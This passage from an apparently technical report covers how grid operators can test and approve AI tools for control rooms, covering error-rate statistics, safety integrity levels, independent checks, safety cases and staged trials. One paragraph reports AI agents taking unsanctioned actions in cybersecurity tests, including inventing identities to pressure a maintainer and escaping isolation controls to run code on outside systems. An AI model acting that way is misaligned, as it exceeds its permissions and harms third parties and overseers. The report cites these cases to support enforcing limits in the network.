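$N$ should count only the uses that could cause the harm in question. Suppose two of the 100 daily questions are about switching, and the grid operator accepts one uncaught wrong answer to such a question in ten years. If 80% of wrong answers are caught, the tool can be wrong about once in 1,460 switching questions, or 0.07% of the time. The other 98 questions are about paperwork, and the operator might accept 100 uncaught errors a year on those. The tool could then be wrong on 1.4% of paperwork questions, about twenty times the rate allowed for switching.

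For a day-ahead forecast, the dangerous error is a peak that exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve, which was 2,500 megawatts in the earlier example. Suppose fast units and purchases from neighbours cover 90% of such shortfalls, and the grid operator again accepts one failure in ten years. (North American planners commonly use a similar criterion, one day of shortage in ten years.) The forecast may then miss that badly on one day a year. But spare power is scarcest on the same hot afternoons when a low forecast is most likely. If it covers only half the shortfalls on those days, the forecast may miss that badly on only one day in five years. Multiplying an average $p$ by an average $1-c$ ignores this correlation and so underestimates the failure rate.

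### What a clean test record supports

If a tool's error rate is $p$, the chance that it gets $n$ independent trials right is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if a tool makes no errors in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about $3/n$. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 trials without an error, and a single error in those trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the error-free bound at 99% confidence as about $4.6/n$.

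Combining this rule with the formula for $p$ gives the time needed to collect the evidence from live use, which is $3(1-c)/T$ years. $N$ has dropped out, because a tool that people use more often gathers evidence faster but also has to be more reliable. With the illustrative figures, the requirements are:

| Use | Uses a year | Tolerated uncaught errors | Share caught | Highest error rate | Clean trials needed | Time in live use |
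|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on paperwork | 35,770 | 100 a year | 80% | 1.4% | 215 | 2 days |
| Answers on switching | 730 | 1 in 10 years | 80% | 0.07% | 4,380 | 6 years |
| Day-ahead forecast | 365 | 1 in 10 years | 90% | 0.27% | 1,095 | 3 years |
| Five-minute dispatch with a strong check | 105,120 | 1 in 10 years | 99% | 0.01% | 31,500 | 4 months |
| Five-minute dispatch with no check | 105,120 | 1 in 10 years | 0 | 0.0001% | 3.2 million | 30 years |

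Six years is too long to wait to approve a question-answering tool, so developers test it with prepared questions and past data, which is much faster. The calculation is then valid only under conditions that tend not to hold in control rooms.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test inputs have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in use. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which one particular combination of inputs switches on. A new user can't learn what happens when that combination occurs from a long failure-free history that never included it. A test set of tidy questions that engineers wrote in an office could likewise miss the abbreviations that operators type during a storm. According to exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved*, the sample sizes in the main safety standard depend on inputs being spread uniformly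 over the possibilities, which control room questions plainly aren't.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 test questions consist of 100 procedures with 30 wordings each. If the tool's index holds a superseded version of one procedure, it will probably get all 30 wordings wrong, and if it holds the right version, the 30 correct answers are close to one piece of evidence. Statisticians approximate the effective number of trials as

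$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the size of each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With $m = 30$ and perfect correlation, 3,000 questions count as 100, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. Even at a correlation of one half they count as about 194. Successive dispatch runs have the same problem, since the grid at 14:05 looks much like the grid at 14:00. The four months in the table are therefore far too optimistic.

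Rare grid conditions are probably the most serious difficulty. If 1% of questions come up in emergencies, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 emergency questions. Even if the model answers all 30 correctly, its error rate in emergencies could be as high as 10%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the tester needs 3,000 emergency questions, which are hard to write because few people have lived through such events. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, point out that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career.

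The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If the experts who mark the answers miss a fifth of the wrong ones, the bound from 3,000 apparently clean trials rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Finally, the rule assumes that the error rate stays constant and that earlier inputs don't affect later ones. The count of trials therefore restarts with each new version of the model, and a chat that remembers earlier questions has to be tested separately from one that starts afresh each time.

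### Safety integrity levels

Other industries express such requirements as safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from the international standard IEC 61508. The standard deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs (IEC, 2022). A SIL applies to a safety function, which is a defined protective action such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. The level is a target for the probability that this function fails dangerously (*Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, 2016).

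There are two scales, one for functions that have to act at most once a year and one for functions that act more often or continuously. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of safety equipment, gives these bands, and the clean records come from Ladkin and Littlewood:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) | Clean record for 95% confidence in the upper limit |
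|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 30 demands or 300,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 300 demands or 3 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3,000 demands or 30 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 30,000 demands or 300 million hours |

A tool that answers two switching questions a day belongs on the hourly scale. At an error rate of 1%, it gives 7.3 wrong answers a year, or about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, more than eighty times the upper limit for SIL 1. It would therefore be a mistake to rate the tool SIL 1 on the first scale because 99% of its answers are correct. One error in ten years, the target in the examples above, is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, which is slightly too high for SIL 1, the lowest level.

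Engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide which level a function needs. They estimate how often a hazard arises, allow for each existing layer of protection, and compare the result with a target. A new layer must close any gap. Suppose a dispatch assistant produces ten dangerous schedules a year and contingency analysis stops nine of them, leaving one. If the target is one event in 200 years, the new layer may fail on at most one demand in 200, which is SIL 2. The calculation multiplies probabilities, so it assumes that all the layers, including the new one, are independent, as *Cyber LOPA* (2020) notes.

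NERC's standards don't require safety integrity levels (SILs), but according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 can apply even to a tool that only supports decisions, if its wrong results may affect safety. Braband and Schäbe seem to disagree in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where they write that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. The two positions are compatible if "can override" means that the operator has the time and the information to do so. For example, if the tool quotes the wrong line rating, an operator who is free to override it may still open a breaker because they have no reason to doubt the rating.

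### Can a generative model have a level?

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe show that this entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system while the system runs, not AI that performs the system's ordinary function.

Under IEC 61508, software qualifies for a safety integrity level through the methods used to specify, design and check it. Ladkin and Littlewood observe that the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the failure rate itself. The methods depend on an assessor being able to trace the specification through the design to the code. An assessor can't do this for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote.

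A member of a safety engineers' mailing list objected that no prescribed measures exist for a language model's safety integrity. Jones (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, replied that the same is true of humans. The comparison is partly fair, since control rooms depend on people who have no safety integrity level (SIL). But grid engineers also install relays that protect equipment whatever the operator does, which is an argument for having protection that doesn't depend on the model either.

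In *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an International Society of Automation briefing that isn't the society's official position, control-system suppliers argue that generative models should never act autonomously in the most critical systems. Their reason is that these models can give different outputs for the same input, so formal methods of proof don't apply to them. The conclusion may well be right, but randomness seems the wrong reason for it, because developers can make a model's output nearly repeatable and the model will still make mistakes, which it will then repeat.

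Braband and Schäbe require only that a system's behaviour be statistically predictable. They would treat the AI's errors like random hardware failures and count both toward the same failure limit. For a SIL 1 function with a limit of 0.1 failures per demand, they assign 0.05 to hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm. Half of the algorithm's share covers wrong classifications, and the other half covers the chance that the training sample gave misleading estimates. Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measurement, which they assume follows a normal distribution. They call the example academic and admit that the analysis gets harder as the model gets more flexible. For a language model, nobody can write down the distribution of possible questions or of the errors that follow, so this method cannot be used to calculate a failure probability.

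Klüver, Greisbach and Kindermann are more optimistic about AI methods in general. In their approach, developers or safety experts rate how far a system meets a list of requirements, and a small neural network indicates the level it could achieve. This could organise an assessment well, but the ratings don't measure how often the system fails.

IEC 61508 is being revised. BSI, the British standards body, has published the scope clause from a draft of the third edition, which covers AI in two "technology classes". The first class needs only IEC 61508, and the second also needs a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A related ISO/IEC report reserves a third class for AI that no known set of methods can bring up to the required standard, and a model that writes free text probably belongs there. The new rules aren't finished, and the comment period on a committee draft of one part of TS 22440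 closed in April 2026. For now, a supplier who claims a SIL for a generative model has no accepted way to justify it.

### Putting the requirement on an independent check

The grid operator may not need a safety integrity level (SIL) for the model. Braband and Schäbe suggest supporting the AI with a sufficiently simple conventional system that has the necessary SIL, checks every dangerous decision and blocks the bad ones. The model can then be opaque, because the conventional system is responsible for safety. The suppliers' briefing describes an older version of this idea. When control devices for very high-impact systems came to contain too much code for formal proof, engineers wrapped them in simple logic devices that they could test completely.

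How well this works depends on whether a simple program can recognise a dangerous output. For dispatch it often can, because a dangerous schedule breaks limits that a power-flow calculation can test. Software can also check switching advice if it turns the answer into a proposed action and simulates it. Forecasts are much harder to check because no law of physics shows that 50,000 megawatts is too low for tomorrow. They have to be compared with another forecast or a range based on similar days, and both can be wrong on an unprecedented day. For an answer about which procedure applies, the only full check may be for a person to read the procedure.

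Where a check is possible, it needs data from a separate source. Suppose a check catches 99% of errors with other causes, but one error in ten comes from a ratings file that it shares with the model. The check misses all of those, so it catches only about 89% of all errors and lets through about eleven times as many as its designers expected. The briefing includes a fictional case of this kind, in which an operator follows an AI assistant's advice and sets a vehicle charging station's limits from a day-ahead forecast. The forecast is wrong, and the station overloads its feeder. Comparing the forecast with live measurements would have given an earlier warning. A second language model is also a doubtful check, because it was probably trained on much the same text and may share the first one's misreadings.

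The check must also cover all the relevant limits, because it can apply every limit it contains correctly and still approve an unsafe schedule if one is missing. For dispatch, the limits include N-1 security (which the earlier schedule for lines A and B failed), voltages, stability, reserves and how fast each generator can change its output. Testing the check on dispatch problems from simulated grids is a good way to look for missing limits.

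Finally, testers need to measure how often the check misses dangerous errors. They can do this by planting such errors and counting how many get through. By the $3/n$ rule, a check that catches all of 300 independent planted errors has a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the planted errors resemble the errors the model makes.

False alarms matter as well. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which advises against letting language models make safety decisions, also tells owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. If 100 of 10,000 schedules are dangerous, a check that catches 99% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones raises 297 alarms, 198 of them false. Operators who see two false alarms for every real one may start to override the check.

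### Advisory use and closed-loop control

In advisory use, $c$ combines the operator's review with any software checks. If the operator catches 80% of errors and an independent check catches 90% of the rest, 2% get through. The operator's catch rate needs evidence, and it depends on workload. An operator might carefully review two switching answers a day but is unlikely to do the same for 288 dispatch recommendations. Operators may also look less closely at a recommendation if they know that software has already approved it. The two checks are then no longer independent, and 2% is an underestimate.

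In closed-loop control, operators can't catch errors that take effect faster than a person can respond. CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. The automatic check then has to meet the whole requirement, and it has to sit between the model and the equipment so that no command can bypass it. It also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks a command. Doing nothing isn't always safe on a grid, because demand keeps changing while generators hold their last settings. CISA recommends thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and Cassiadoro and colleagues say that operators won't accept a tool unless they can take manual control when it malfunctions.

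The suppliers' briefing would allow generative models to guide operators in the most critical systems, but only if a person makes the final decision. It also includes a story about how this arrangement could erode, in which operators find their AI tools useful, come to depend on them, and eventually let them operate breakers because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error. But the tools would have seemed this reliable while people and software were still catching their mistakes. If these layers catch 99% of dangerous errors, a tool that makes ten dangerous errors a year would cause only about one incident in ten years.

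## Methods for showing that a tool is fit for use

To find out how good a tool is without people and software catching its mistakes, a grid operator has to test it before anyone depends on it, then widen its role in steps. CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, moving to realistic systems outside live operation, and only then testing in production. For a control room, this could become six stages:

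| Stage | Evidence to collect | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement of permitted uses | The tasks, users and data the tool may handle, and the harm a wrong output could do in each task | Nobody can explain how an operator would notice a wrong output, or existing software does the job as well |
| Offline tests | Error rates on past data or prepared questions, split by task and by grid condition | Any one task exceeds its limit, even if the average is good |
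| Shadow operation | Outputs on live data, compared with the existing process and with what happened | The tool does clearly worse than it did offline |
| Trials in a training simulator | The share of planted errors that operators catch, including in simulated emergencies | Operators catch fewer than the safety argument assumes |
| Limited advisory use | Checked answers, overrides and near misses from one desk | A wrong switching answer gets past everyone, or operators use the tool for tasks outside the statement |
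| Wider use with monitoring | Random audits, warnings about unusual inputs, drills without the tool | Errors in the audits pass a limit set in advance |

Stopping usually means going back a stage, and sometimes abandoning the tool. The grid operator should write down each condition for stopping before the stage begins, because a team that has spent a year on a tool will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

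### From the laboratory to the shift

A useful statement of permitted uses is narrow enough to test. Testers can check "Finds and quotes the current procedure for an outage request, and does not say whether a line can come out of service", but "Supports operators during outages" is too vague. CISA gives a fictional example of an assessment, for an AI tool that predicts generator failures. The assessment states the goal (30 days' warning), the risk (replacing parts too early) and measures of success such as 25% less downtime, and it requires false alarms to be rare enough not to tire the operators. CISA also wants owners to ask first whether an established technology would do. An ordinary search engine might be enough for a few hundred procedures.

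Only offline tests can practically provide the thousands of trials that the stricter error limits require, because each trial takes few resources to run. The later stages are mainly used to check whether those trials were realistic.

Shadow operation suits forecasts best, because engineers can measure each forecast's error against the next day's actual demand. A dispatch assistant is harder to judge. If nobody follows its schedule, engineers can't observe whether the schedule would have worked, so they have to run it through contingency analysis instead. To test a question-answering tool, the grid operator could collect questions that its control room staff already ask colleagues or look up by hand, put them to the tool without showing staff the answers, and have experts mark those answers.

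At two switching questions a day, three months of this gives about 180 questions. A perfect score would only show that the error rate is below about 1.7%, far above the 0.07% limit in the earlier example. But if the tool got 1% of the prepared questions wrong and gets 5% of the real ones wrong, the prepared questions were too easy, and the thousands of clean offline trials are much weaker evidence than they seemed.

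Testers can use a training simulator to measure the share of errors that operators catch, for which the earlier calculations used a made-up figure. They plant wrong answers, such as line B's winter rating on a July afternoon, and count how many operators act on them. If the safety argument relies on operators catching 80% of errors and they catch 30 out of 50 (60%), the tool isn't ready. People in a simulator expect trouble, so they are probably more alert than on a quiet night shift, and the real catch rate may be even lower.

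In limited advisory use, operators at a single desk use the tool, perhaps on day shifts when engineers are nearby, and can still find answers the old way. They should use it for paperwork first and for switching questions later. One uncaught error on a switching question should halt the trial. If the target is one such error in ten years, a tool that meets it has only about a 2.5% chance of producing one in three months, so an error that early would mean the estimates behind the approval were probably wrong.

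Once the tool is in wide use, experts can't mark every answer. Suppose they mark a random sample of 50 answers to paperwork questions each week, and the error limit for these questions is 1.4%. A tool at the limit would produce four or more errors in a weekly sample about once in three and a half years, so four errors is a reasonable trigger for withdrawing it. But this trigger is slow, because if the error rate rose to 5%, only about one weekly sample in four would contain that many errors. Larger samples would shorten the delay but take more expert time.

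### The safety case

Engineers use a safety case to explain why these results justify using the tool. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards and regulations already require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, splitting the main claim into sub-claims until evidence supports each one directly, and write the assumptions alongside.

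For a tool that finds procedures, the main claim might be: "On a normal shift, certified operators at this control centre can use version 3 of the tool to find and quote current procedures, and no more than 100 wrong answers a year will go uncaught." A short case for it could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool searches only current procedures | Daily comparison of its index with the official register; a test with planted superseded documents | Urgent revisions go out by email before they reach the register |
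| If the right passage is in the index, the tool finds it and reports it correctly | Offline tests and shadow operation | The test questions were tidier than real ones |
| If the passage isn't there, the tool declines to answer | Questions that no procedure covers | The tool accepts a passage about similar equipment |
| Operators read the cited passage before they act | Simulator trials with planted errors | Operators stop checking after months of correct answers |
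| The tool can't change settings or data | Inspection and attempted intrusion through its connections | The supplier adds a feature that opens a new connection |
| Operators can work without it | Timed drills | New staff never learned the old method |

The last column lists defeaters, which *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes as challenges to the completeness or soundness of the argument. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), reviewers gather evidence for or against each defeater. They can set it aside if the evidence refutes it, but the developers must change the argument or the system if the evidence sustains it. Reviewers may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt. Until they have dealt with every defeater, the evidence doesn't support the main claim.

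*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each doubt with its rationale, the assumption behind it and its severity. For the doubt about tidy test questions, the rationale is that the evidence covers a narrower range of questions than the claim does. The assumption is that abbreviations and typing errors make the search worse, and the severity depends on whether the search then returns nothing or returns the wrong procedure. Shadow operation can settle the doubt. If the tool does much worse on real questions, the developers might have the software expand abbreviations before it searches, then test again.

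The doubt about whether control room staff will keep checking the model's answers is harder to resolve, because no trial before deployment lasts long enough. The grid operator would have to accept that some doubt remains and keep planting harmless errors during normal use, or design the screen to show the source passage before the model's summary.

A safety case can also mislead. *Defeater Cards* warns of superficial arguments and of confidence figures that people can manipulate to look rigorous. The team that writes the case usually wants the tool approved, so outsiders should write the doubts about it. Written reasons matter most for the doubts the team dismisses, because a later reviewer can then check whether those reasons still hold.

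Paterson and colleagues, who work at the University of York, have developed a method called AMLAS for building a safety case while a machine-learning model is in development. It has six stages:

1. Define the model's role in the larger system.
2. Turn the system's safety needs into requirements for the model.
3. Check the data for training and testing.
4. Check how the developers trained the model.
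5. Test the finished model on inputs it hasn't seen.
6. Check that it still meets the safety needs inside the system where it will work.

A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. The second stage guards against unsuitable targets, such as the average error in the earlier forecasting example. A better requirement for that model might allow its peak forecast to be more than 2,500 megawatts too low on at most one day a year.

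AMLAS suits a load forecaster that a grid operator trains on its own data. It suits a hosted language model less well, and Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning rather than large language models. A grid operator usually can't inspect the supplier's training data or training process, so it can't complete the third and fourth stages for the model itself. It has to rely more on testing the finished tool and on the documents the tool searches, which it does control. *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, explains that York's companion guidance, SACE, covers the whole system in its environment in eight stages. A control room probably needs this wider view more, because so much depends on what the operator does with an answer.

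### When the supplier changes the model

The safety case above applies only to version 3 of the tool, and some later changes may never reach the utility's approval process. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, gives the example of a supplier that turns on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years ago. An employee might also connect an approved tool to a new source of data. Ampyx Cyber starts with an inventory of every AI tool, what it connects to and how its output shapes the work, because a utility can't set a trigger for re-testing a tool it hasn't listed.

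NERC's November 2024 white paper lists version control, change management, and data provenance, quality and lineage as things utilities should manage. Provenance is where data came from, and lineage is what has happened to it since. A line rating might start on a manufacturer's data sheet, then be adjusted for the season and copied into a spreadsheet. If the tool quotes the wrong rating, the provenance and lineage records show where the error got in.

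The simplest protection is a pinned version, where the contract obliges the supplier to keep serving one named version until the customer chooses to move. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so pinning a hosted model only gives the customer time to test the new one. A model on the grid operator's own machines can stay the same for as long as the operator wants. CISA advises buyers to ask for the ability to turn AI features on and off, and for notice whenever the supplier finds signs that its AI can give improper advice.

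Before each change to the tool, testers run a fixed regression set of questions with known correct answers. NERC's CIP-010 standard already requires approval for changes to the systems it covers, but its required checks cover security faults, so testing the answers is up to the grid operator. The total score can rise even when an update introduces new errors. If the old version gets 490 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 492, the update may have fixed eight errors and introduced six, possibly including one about switching. Testers therefore need to compare the versions question by question and block the update if it makes any switching answer worse.

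Testers should ask each question more than once, because developers usually build some randomness into language models. If the tool gets a question wrong 5% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss the fault, while 20 attempts have a 64% chance of revealing it.

A regression set becomes less useful over time. If developers keep adjusting the tool until it passes, the score reflects those adjustments more than the tool's ability, so testers should keep some questions hidden from the developers. Testers also have to update the answers when procedures change.

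Rollback means returning to the previous version if the new one turns out worse. The team needs to roll back the model, its instructions and its connections to other software together, because it tested them together. The grid operator needs separate version control for documents, because restoring last month's document index would bring back superseded procedures. The team also needs to run a short test after a rollback, because it hasn't tested the old model with the new documents.

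Conditions can change after a tool has been tested. NERC's white paper calls for warnings when inputs leave the range of the training data. A load forecasting tool can compare tomorrow's temperature with the highest in its records. It should also check combinations such as temperature and month, since a temperature that is ordinary in July may be unprecedented in April. The grid operator doesn't know the training range of a hosted language model, so the question-answering tool needs other warnings. For example, it can warn the user when its search finds no closely matching passage, or when a question names equipment that appears in no document. Any of these warnings means that the tests give no reason to trust the output, though it may still be correct.

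### Logs and read-only connections

Suppose an operator takes line A out of service on the tool's advice and line B overloads. The cause might be that the search returned B's winter rating, or that it returned the summer rating and the model misreported it. The remedies are different, and the answer on the screen looks the same in both cases. An investigator can tell them apart if the log contains:

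- the question as the operator typed it, with the time and the user
- every passage and live value the tool read, with its version or timestamp
- the version of the model, its instructions and its settings
- each command the model sent to other software, and the result
- the answer, and the result of any independent check
- what the operator did next

Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer is no substitute for a log, because the model would only generate new text. CISA says the AI should have its own identity in the logs, distinct from any ordinary user or machine, so that investigators can separate its actions from a person's. In the fictional charging-station incident in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, the operator discovers the AI's part in the failure by reviewing an activity logbook. Ampyx Cyber asks whether utilities log prompts, tool calls and outbound messages well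 enough to reconstruct an incident. The log will also contain any confidential material the tool read, so it needs the same protection as the original documents.

A read-only connection lets a tool see data but not change it. CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes selected data out to the AI system, using a one-way transfer if the data has to reach a business network. The model then works on a copy and has no lasting path back to the equipment. The copy may be several minutes old, so each answer should show the time of its data. This arrangement prevents the tool from opening a breaker itself, but an operator could still open one on the tool's advice.

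A connection that prevents a model from touching anything is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction not to. Ampyx Cyber cites a report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Ampyx Cyber also cites OpenAI's report on its own cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, in which models got around their isolation controls and ran code on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both cases involved hacking tasks, so the UK rate doesn't apply to a tool that searches procedures. But they are good reasons to enforce limits in the network, including during offline tests.

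### Working without the tool

The tool will sometimes fail, and a hosted one may well fail during a storm, when communication links go down. CISA wants companies' safety and incident procedures to cover these failures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. For a forecasting tool, the replacement can be a simpler model that runs all the time. For dispatch, it is the existing optimisation software. For question-answering, it is the procedures themselves, in a form that operators can search without the tool.

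Staff must also be able to use whatever replaces the tool when it fails. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they need during a failure. A grid operator could measure its staff's speed and accuracy on standard tasks before it introduces the tool, then repeat the test without the tool every few months. If staff have become slower or make more mistakes, they need more practice, or the tool should do less. New staff have no earlier results for comparison, so they should learn the manual method first.

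### A bright line for autonomous action

Staged trials leave the final decision to the grid operator's judgement. In *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a working group of control-system suppliers proposes fixed limits as well, which it calls bright-line criteria. They depend on how critical the controlled system is and on whether the AI is generative:

| Criticality, with the grid example | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
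|---|---|---|
| Highest: high-impact systems under CIP-002 | May guide the operator, who decides; no autonomous action | May act in a closed loop in place of the operator |
| Middle: medium-impact systems | May suggest specific actions; the operator decides | May carry out actions autonomously |
| Lowest: low-impact systems | May take limited autonomous actions as a virtual assistant | May act fully autonomously |

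The criteria call for extensive testing of generative tools at every level. At the upper two levels, they also recommend red-teaming, in which testers attack the tool with known methods of manipulation. The group draws its bright line between the highest and middle levels. This is confusing, because generative AI still needs a human decision at the middle level and becomes autonomous only at the lowest.

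The advantages of a fixed limit are that a supplier can build it into a product, an auditor can check it, and it doesn't depend on an estimated error rate. A large control centre is normally high-impact, so the limit would confine language models there to giving advice.

The distinction between types of AI is less convincing. The group trusts other machine learning more because it considers those methods deterministic and testable. Yet in the group's own story about the charging station, the wrong forecast comes from a support vector machine, a conventional machine-learning method. Under the criteria, such a model could act without an operator even at the highest level. The criteria are also too lenient on low-impact sites, because one assistant may serve many of them. They make more sense as an upper limit on what a language model may do than as permission for anything below that limit.

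### Extreme conditions

Even a tool that passes every stage may never have been tested in the conditions where its errors would do the most damage. If a type of emergency happens once in ten years, a six-month trial has about a 5% chance of including one, so the trial provides very little evidence of how the tool would behave in such an emergency.

Simulators help because instructors can stage as many emergencies as they like, but only ones that somebody has thought of. Replaying a famous blackout can also overstate how well a language model would handle the next one, because its training data may include the public investigation report.

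Grid operators could also pool their experience. NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024) proposes RETINA, a programme in which NERC's regional bodies would coordinate trials of new technologies, including generative AI. NERC already allows field tests, but only after it has accepted a proposal to write or revise a standard, so a utility has to identify a gap in the rules before it can start. RETINA would let utilities run trials before identifying a gap. If twenty utilities took part, they would collect twenty years of experience in one year, but this would be weaker evidence than twenty separate years because neighbouring utilities share the same heatwaves. Good answers from one company's procedures also don't prove that the tool can handle another's. The white paper presents RETINA only as a concept for the regions to develop.

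The more dependable response is to limit the tool to conditions in which it has passed its tests. The statement of permitted uses could require operators to stop using it for switching advice once they declare an emergency. They would then lose its help when they are busiest, and the advice on load shedding that ERCOT hopes for would be among the last uses approved. These drawbacks seem acceptable because switching advice could lead someone to open a breaker. A search that only displays the current procedure could stay available, because the operator reads the original text instead of relying on the model's version.

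## Load forecasting: tests on past data

Load forecasting is the easiest of the three uses to test offline, because utilities can compare forecasts with years of recorded demand. Researchers have published many accuracy figures for language models on this task, but most are averages, so readers can learn little from them about errors on the few afternoons a year when a bad forecast could leave the grid short of power.

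### How a test scores a forecast

The tester divides the demand record by date. The model is trained on the oldest part, developers use the middle part to choose its settings, and the most recent part stays hidden until the final test. Holding out random hours would make the test too easy, because the model would have the demand just before and just after each missing hour. The tester then steps through the hidden period and gives the model only the information a forecaster had at the time. An easy mistake is to supply the weather that actually occurred. On Monday, a forecaster has only a weather forecast for Tuesday, and any error in it carries over into the demand forecast.

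The most common score is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat{y}_t - y_t|}{y_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the actual demand in hour $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast. Suppose demand is 50,000 megawatts in one hour and 40,000 in another, and the model forecasts 49,000 and 41,200. The errors are 2% and 3%, so the MAPE is 2.5%. The first forecast was too low and the second too high, but MAPE ignores the direction of an error. The same miss in megawatts also counts for less at peak demand. A miss of 1,200 megawatts is a 4% error when demand is 30,000 at night, but only 2% when it is 60,000 on a hot afternoon.

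Two related scores are the mean absolute error, which averages the size of the forecast errors in megawatts, and the mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging so that large errors count for more.

Pinball loss scores a forecast of a level that demand should exceed only with a stated probability. If the model gives $\hat{y}$ as the level that demand will stay below with probability $q$, the loss is

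$$L_q = \max\{\,q\,(y - \hat{y}),\ (1-q)(\hat{y} - y)\,\}$$

Suppose the model's forecast for the 90% level is 62,000 megawatts, so $q$ is 0.9. If demand reaches 65,000, the loss is 0.9 × 3,000 = 2,700. If demand is 59,000, the loss is 0.1 × 3,000 = 300. A forecast that is too low therefore has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when the forecast is the true 90% level.

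### What the language model does in a forecast

In the most direct design, the model receives past demand as digits and writes the next values. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that the software that splits text into tokens can split similar numbers in different ways, which hides how close they are. An early system called LLMTime puts a space between digits so that each becomes its own token, but this makes the input much longer. *A General Framework for Load Forecasting based on Pre-trained Large Language Model* (2024) turns demand records into sentences. Its rate of hallucinated forecasts fell to 0% only after the numbers were separated from the descriptions. A well-formed forecast can still be inaccurate, for example 5% too low.

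Most recent designs cut the demand record into short stretches instead of writing it out as text. A small trainable layer converts each stretch into the kind of internal vector that the language model normally computes from words. The language model processes these vectors, usually with its own weights frozen, and another small layer converts the result into megawatts. Because a model used this way writes no sentences, it can't invent facts, but it also can't explain its forecast.

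A language model can also turn text into an input for a numerical forecaster. In *A Load Forecasting Method Based on Large Language Model Considering Numerical-Text Separation*, Sun, Yang and colleagues encode the text with a frozen language model, process the numbers with a small neural network, and join the two results. *GRAFT* (2025), from Wuhan University, matches news, social media posts and policy announcements to grid demand. It reports better accuracy than strong baselines in several regions and good results when events disturb demand. This design seems more sensible than the others because text can contain information missing from past demand, such as a notice that a steelworks will close for a week.

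Other systems use a language model to manage forecasts that ordinary methods produce. In *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* (2025), several language-model agents run the steps of a forecasting project, and accuracy improves when users contribute sound insight at key stages. A control room would need to know how much a user's mistaken insight worsens the forecast. Xu and colleagues describe a system for small local grids that coordinates the forecasts of three standard methods, though its developers tested it on synthetic data.

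The survey also covers systems in which the language model writes a forecasting program. This helps with assurance because engineers can read the program, keep it unchanged when the supplier updates the language model, and test it like any other software. However, the system may try many candidate programs on the same stretch of data and pick one that fits it by luck, so the final test needs data that the search never used.

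### Forecasting with little history

Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Empower Pre-trained Large Language Models for Building-level Load Forecasting*, cover forecasting for buildings with almost no records, a problem where a language model might plausibly help. Their method, BlackInter, places small trainable layers around a frozen Llama-7B, an open language model from Meta. One layer averages in the demand of similar buildings, and another extracts patterns of growth and decay. The method uses the past 18 hours of demand to forecast the next three.

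The main test covers ten homes and ten hotels in Colorado over ten days in late December, with three days for training, one for choosing settings and six for the test. Zhou and Wang compare BlackInter with four other neural networks. In some versions of the test, all the models first learn from buildings in Washington, where demand resembles Colorado's, or in Hawaii, where it doesn't. The figures below are MAPE:

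| Training data | Homes: BlackInter | Homes: best rival | Hotels: BlackInter | Hotels: best rival |
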